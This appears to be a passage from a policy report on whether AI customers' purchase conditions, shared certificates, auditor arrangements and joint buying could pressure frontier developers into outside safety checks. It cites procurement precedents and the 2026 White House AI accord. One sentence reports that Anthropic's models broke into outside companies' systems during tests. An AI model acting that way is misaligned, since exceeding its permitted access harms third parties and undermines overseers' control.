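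Claude Gov was already separate from the commercial models, so Anthropic could have given the Pentagon everything it asked for without changing its other products, including the version the hospital clerk uses. A buyer that wants a safeguard removed is therefore often easier to satisfy than one that wants safer training, because all of a developer's models share that training.

The exclusion can also spread through contractors that have no view on the dispute. Suppose the billing company had built its software on Claude and sold some of it to military hospitals. It would have to stop using Claude for that work, and it might not know whether the ban also covered an accounting tool its staff use for every customer. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely because of such doubts. Two versions of the software would cost more to run than one,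 so the Pentagon's decision could also determine which model civilian hospitals get.

Governments can also use this legal power to push for stronger safeguards. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate choice about how a model behaves, a later administration could exclude a developer for making its safeguards too easy to remove, or for training a model to help with tasks the administration considered dangerous. It could then tell every defense contractor to stop using that model in its military work. People who want buyers to use their purchasing power to make AI safer might welcome such an order, but it would rest on the same broad discretion that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

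## Whether purchase conditions spread through standards, certificates and joint buying

A purchase condition binds the seller only in that sale. If a health authority requires outside checks, South can have one model checked for the authority's hospitals and keep selling unchecked models to everyone else, much as Anthropic made Claude Gov only for national security work. To change the whole market, the condition would also have to affect what other customers buy.

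Purchase conditions can spread in three ways. A seller may find it cheaper to make one product that satisfies its most demanding customer than to make two. Many buyers may ask for the same certificate, which the seller has to earn only once. Or buyers may make a demand together, so that refusing it costs the seller far more than refusing a single buyer would.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a million computer monitors a year, 100,000 of them to the government, and the government starts requiring a feature that costs $1 per monitor. Adding it to the other 900,000 monitors costs $900,000 a year. If making and stocking a separate government model would cost $3 million a year, the manufacturer adds the feature to every monitor, and private buyers get it without asking.

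Stronger security during training would likewise reach every customer, but testing before release would do so only if the rule covered all releases.

### Cities that bought green buildings

The best evidence that public buying can change private buying comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines Californian cities that required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED. LEED awards points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land.

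Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 and matched 26 adopters with 180 other cities that had similar populations and shares of Toyota Prius cars. They used the Prius share as a measure of environmental preferences. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations.

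For each year that a city's rule had been in force, private builders there registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED than builders in the matched cities, about 30% of the average total of 7.4. Registrations were also about 12% higher in cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did, so faster permits for green projects in the cities with rules can't explain the whole effect.

A second analysis, which followed each city over time, gave weaker results. The increase was clear among adopters' neighbours, but among adopters themselves it was too imprecise to rule out chance. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were only 26 adopters. Simcoe and Toffel didn't measure whether the buildings used less energy.

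They think the rules worked by breaking a deadlock. Architects and contractors didn't want to train in LEED until builders asked for it, and builders didn't want to commit to LEED until enough people were trained. City projects gave architects and contractors a guaranteed customer, and about 22% more of them qualified. If the rules had mainly raised awareness, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, but it wasn't.

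### Computers that sleep and software for everyone

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that switch to a low-power sleep mode when idle. According to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012), manufacturers named weak demand as the biggest obstacle, and the marketing department at one large company had told product staff not to bother.

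In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy qualifying energy-efficient computers. His order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), described the government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues recall in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that participation "skyrocketed" almost overnight, because manufacturers feared losing federal sales and falling behind with other customers. By the end of 1994 more than 2,000 models qualified, and every major manufacturer was taking part.

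These accounts come from the agency that ran the label and from people who worked on federal energy purchasing, and neither compares the result with what would have happened without the order. The label was less than a year old in April 1993, so participation would probably have grown anyway. But manufacturers had shown so little interest beforehand that the order very likely made a large difference.

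The condition was also easy to meet because laptops already had sleep circuits. Anyone with a power meter could check compliance, and the buyer's own electricity bill fell. A 2001 order on standby power, which devices draw while switched off, had the same advantages. Harris and colleagues estimate that compliance typically cost at most $1 per device and saved about $10 of electricity over its life. They forecast that after five years the savings in the wider market would be about 17 times the agencies' own.

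Federal purchasing seems to have achieved less for accessibility. Since 2001, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act has required agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use, such as software that works with a screen reader. Software companies usually sell agencies the same product they sell everyone else, so a fix for one agency can reach private customers. Universities and some companies have also started asking sellers for the form that describes how accessible their products are.

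But sellers usually fill in that form themselves, and if no product fully complies, an agency may buy the one that comes closest. In a 2023 government-wide assessment, GSA found that fewer than a third of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the rules. Agencies made many of these themselves, so the finding is better evidence of weak enforcement than of what happened to private software. No study with a comparison group seems to have measured the effect on private customers.

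The exception for the closest product would matter a lot for AI, because an agency that needed the most capable model could buy it even if it came from the least careful developer.

### How AI models compare

Governments buy a much smaller share of frontier AI than they do of buildings, or than they did of computers in 1993. Simcoe and Toffel cite an estimate that American governments account for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, whereas the same governments supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Large companies would therefore have to play the role that cities played for LEED.

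AI buyers also gain less for themselves. Simcoe and Toffel cite studies in which green buildings earned 3 to 5% more rent, so private builders had a reason to copy the city. Outside checks of a model's hacking ability mostly protect people other than the buyer. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about applying their findings where the government's share is small or the direct benefits are few, and both are true of AI.

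AI does resemble green building in its shortage of qualified people. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small outside evaluators, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". If large customers required outside evaluations, more organisations would have a reason to train evaluators, and later buyers could impose the requirement more easily.

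### What a certificate would have to attest

A shared certificate could avoid much duplicated work. If South's 5,000 customers each spent $50,000 inspecting it, together they would spend $250 million. A single $5 million audit would work out to $1,000 per customer, and customers could ask for the certificate without employing anyone who understands AI testing.

For customers to tell North from South, though, the certificate would have to state which version of the model outsiders tested and when, so that customers could see whether the tests came before release. It would also have to cover the model with its safeguards on and off, the security of the training systems, the isolation of the test environment and any recent accidents. Because developers release new models every few months, it would have to expire quickly.

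The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for an organisation's system for managing AI. *How AI Vendors Are Reshaping Third-Party Risk Management*, in Today's General Counsel, lists the standard's subjects as policy, risk management, transparency, human oversight, data governance and continuous improvement. Auditors check that a company has procedures for these and follows them, but the company makes many of the decisions about acceptable risk. South could still qualify after recording that it had considered outside hacking checks and decided against them.

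Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025, but its models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. The auditor may still have been right, because a company can have sound procedures for managing risk and misconfigure a test.

AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, older frameworks predate widespread business use of such agents. AIUC-1 is closer to a product test than ISO/IEC 42001 is, but it is not an evaluation of the underlying model or an audit of the developer.

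| Proof | What examiners look at | What a customer learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Procedures for managing AI | Whether the company assigns and reviews responsibility for risks | Whether its limits are strict enough |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | How well the agent resists attacks | How the developer trained the underlying model |
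| Model evaluation | One version of a model | What the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail | Security in the laboratory, and later versions |
| Developer audit | Security, test environments, accident records and release decisions | Whether the developer does what it promises | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |

A buyer worried about public safety would need both the model evaluation and the developer audit. An evaluation that shows a model is dangerous may not show how easily it could be stolen, and a developer could have excellent security even if nobody has measured what its model can do.

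### Who asks AI suppliers for proof

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) contains one of the clearest public requirements. Every company that supplies Microsoft with AI systems, including developers of large language models, must obtain either an independent assessment against Microsoft's own AI rules or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's compliance before staff can start a new engagement, so a supplier that ignores the rule can lose sales.

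Microsoft's requirement has become broader. An earlier version made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory only for sensitive uses, such as those with legal or psychological effects on people, according to Schellman, a firm that issues such certificates. But Microsoft still asks only for proof of good management, which a developer can supply without letting outsiders test its models. It is also not public whether Microsoft holds the largest developers to the same rule in the contracts it negotiates with them.

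In a February 2026 letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, JPMorgan Chase tells suppliers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. It also asks for watermarking or disclosure of AI-made content, record keeping and human oversight. The bank says it relies on these features to meet its own legal duties. The letter doesn't mention a certificate, an evaluation or an audit.

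Other banks may ask for more in private. *ISO 42001 becomes new baseline for AI vendor trust*, from the trade site FinTech Global, reports that regulation is pushing banks and asset managers to write such criteria into their tenders, but it doesn't name any that have done so. It also reports that more than half of the vendors promoting AI features in a ranking by the research firm Gartner lacked an ISO 42001 certificate, which doesn't fit well with the headline's claim that the standard is becoming a baseline.

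AIUC-1 has the most organised support from buyers. According to KPMG, an accounting firm that has had one of its own agents certified, more than 250 security leaders from large American companies belong to a consortium that helps shape the standard. Other certified companies include Harvey and Cursor. These companies are integrators, so the certificate applies to the products they build and changes little for the developer of the underlying model.

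Insurers could in principle demand strong proof of safety, because they pay when things go wrong. In late 2025, however, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies, which would spare them from judging how careful anyone had been. No insurer is publicly known to require an evaluation or audit of a frontier developer before covering that developer's customers. An insurer that did would still care mainly about the losses it had insured, and an integrator's policy is unlikely to cover an accident in South's laboratory.

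### The auditors due by the end of December

Developers have promised, for reasons unrelated to a purchasing rule, to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

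In December the companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each board should aim to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

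The auditors' task may be narrower than it sounds. Under the accord, much of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so South can pass even if its controls are intended to do very little. The December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), mentions an auditor to "monitor model safety", which could mean much more, but it doesn't specify what the auditor would measure.

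Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but the criticism is hard to dispute.

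It is unclear who will pay the evaluators and how much they will see. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, some of their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

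Some buyers may not trust the evaluators either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI causing catastrophes. Those ties don't make a test result wrong, but evaluators will find it easier to answer such critics if outsiders can repeat their methods.

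Past promises suggest that companies will vary widely in how well they keep their commitments. Sixteen companies eventually signed the voluntary commitments that the White House introduced in 2023. Researchers used public evidence up to the end of 2024 to score how well each company had kept them, and gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%.

Customers could use their contracts to make the new promise firmer. The accord is meant to increase customers' confidence, but none of its four layers of control gives them the auditors' reports. A bank negotiating a multi-year deal with Anthropic could ask for the report on each new model and the right to cancel its minimum spending commitment if the report doesn't arrive. The developers have already promised to hire auditors, so sharing the results would be a small concession unless the results were bad.

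The request would be more useful if buyers followed Desai's advice and asked who did the assessment, whether the assessors were qualified, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. A clean report is worth much less if the assessing firm helped design the controls, or if the developer could stop it from reporting unfavourable findings.

### Box-ticking and auditors' pay

Critics of certificates argue that companies learn to meet a certificate's requirements and neglect its purpose. Simcoe and Toffel similarly note that a sharp threshold can lead suppliers to cluster just above it, including some who would otherwise have done better. Energy Star at first required only that a computer have a sleep mode, which saves no electricity if nobody turns it on.

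The EPA later required manufacturers to turn on sleep mode in advance, and lowered the power it could use from 30 watts to 2 or less. A weak standard can therefore improve if someone keeps revising it. For AI, that would mean keeping some test questions secret and replacing tests once developers have trained their models to pass them. Updating the standard would be harder than it was for the EPA, which could keep measuring watts, because the dangerous abilities worth testing for change with each generation of models.

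Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who examine them, and an auditor that delivers bad news may not be hired again. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

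AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since there are few evaluators and many will hope to work for a developer one day. It is also harder to check how careful a company was six months ago than to remeasure pollution. But the experiment is good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. Buyers could refuse reports from auditors whom the developer alone had chosen.

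### Asking together

A developer has more reason to accept a demand when large customers make it together. On the earlier figures, outside checks and the delays they cause might cost a developer of Anthropic's size $460 million a year, so it should agree to them only if a customer spending $2.2 billion is at least 42% likely to leave if refused. If its five largest customers, which spend about $11 billion in total, threatened to leave together, a chance of about 8% that they would all leave would be enough.

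Each of the five would prefer the other four to do it, because a company that stayed out would get the same safer model without spoiling its relationship with the developer. One remedy is a conditional pledge, which spares any company from having to go first. Each company promises to require an audit report only once others with, say, $5 billion of combined spending have promised the same.

Even with a pledge, the group might decide that checks that mostly protect outsiders aren't worth the price. Buyers have cooperated most readily to protect themselves. For example, the security chiefs of large banks helped Anthropic redesign its data retention rule.

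Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so rivals that jointly refuse to buy from a supplier may be breaking the law. A good purpose is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that low bids would endanger the public.

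Buyers can do a lot to reduce this risk by helping an independent body write a standard that any developer can meet, avoiding discussion of prices, and each deciding separately whether to require the standard. American courts usually judge such standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to raise competition concerns if the buyers' combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

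Legal threats can break up even a lawful arrangement. In 2023 many members left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a group of insurers with shared climate goals, after Republican state attorneys general suggested that it might violate antitrust law, though no court had ruled against it. Companies that jointly pressed AI developers on safety could face similar threats, especially if the administration in office opposed their demands. Public agencies that buy together under a statute run much less risk, but they spend too little on frontier models to replace the large companies as a source of pressure.

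### Selling to customers who ask for nothing

A developer can also refuse a purchase condition and let the customers who set it leave. Suppose two developers, North and South, each have half the market, and customers with 30% of all spending start requiring outside checks, which only North has. Half of those customers already buy from North, and the rest move there. North runs short of computing power and raises its price, so some customers who don't care about checks move to South. Each developer may end up with half the market again, and South still has no outside checks.

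The result is different if customers with 70% of spending require the checks. North can't serve them all, and South has to do the checks to sell to the ones North turns away. A condition is much more likely to change South's conduct once the buyers who insist on it need more than the careful developers can supply. If computing power is plentiful, a smaller group could be enough, because North could take South's customers without raising its price and South would have nobody to replace them.

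Buyers can make the split harder by requiring checks on every model a developer releases, so that South can't qualify with one specially tested version. But this also makes qualifying more expensive, and a developer with enough other customers may decide not to do it. Hosts of open-weight models might also gain some of the business, since a customer that requires no proof can buy from them even if nobody has audited the company that trained the model.
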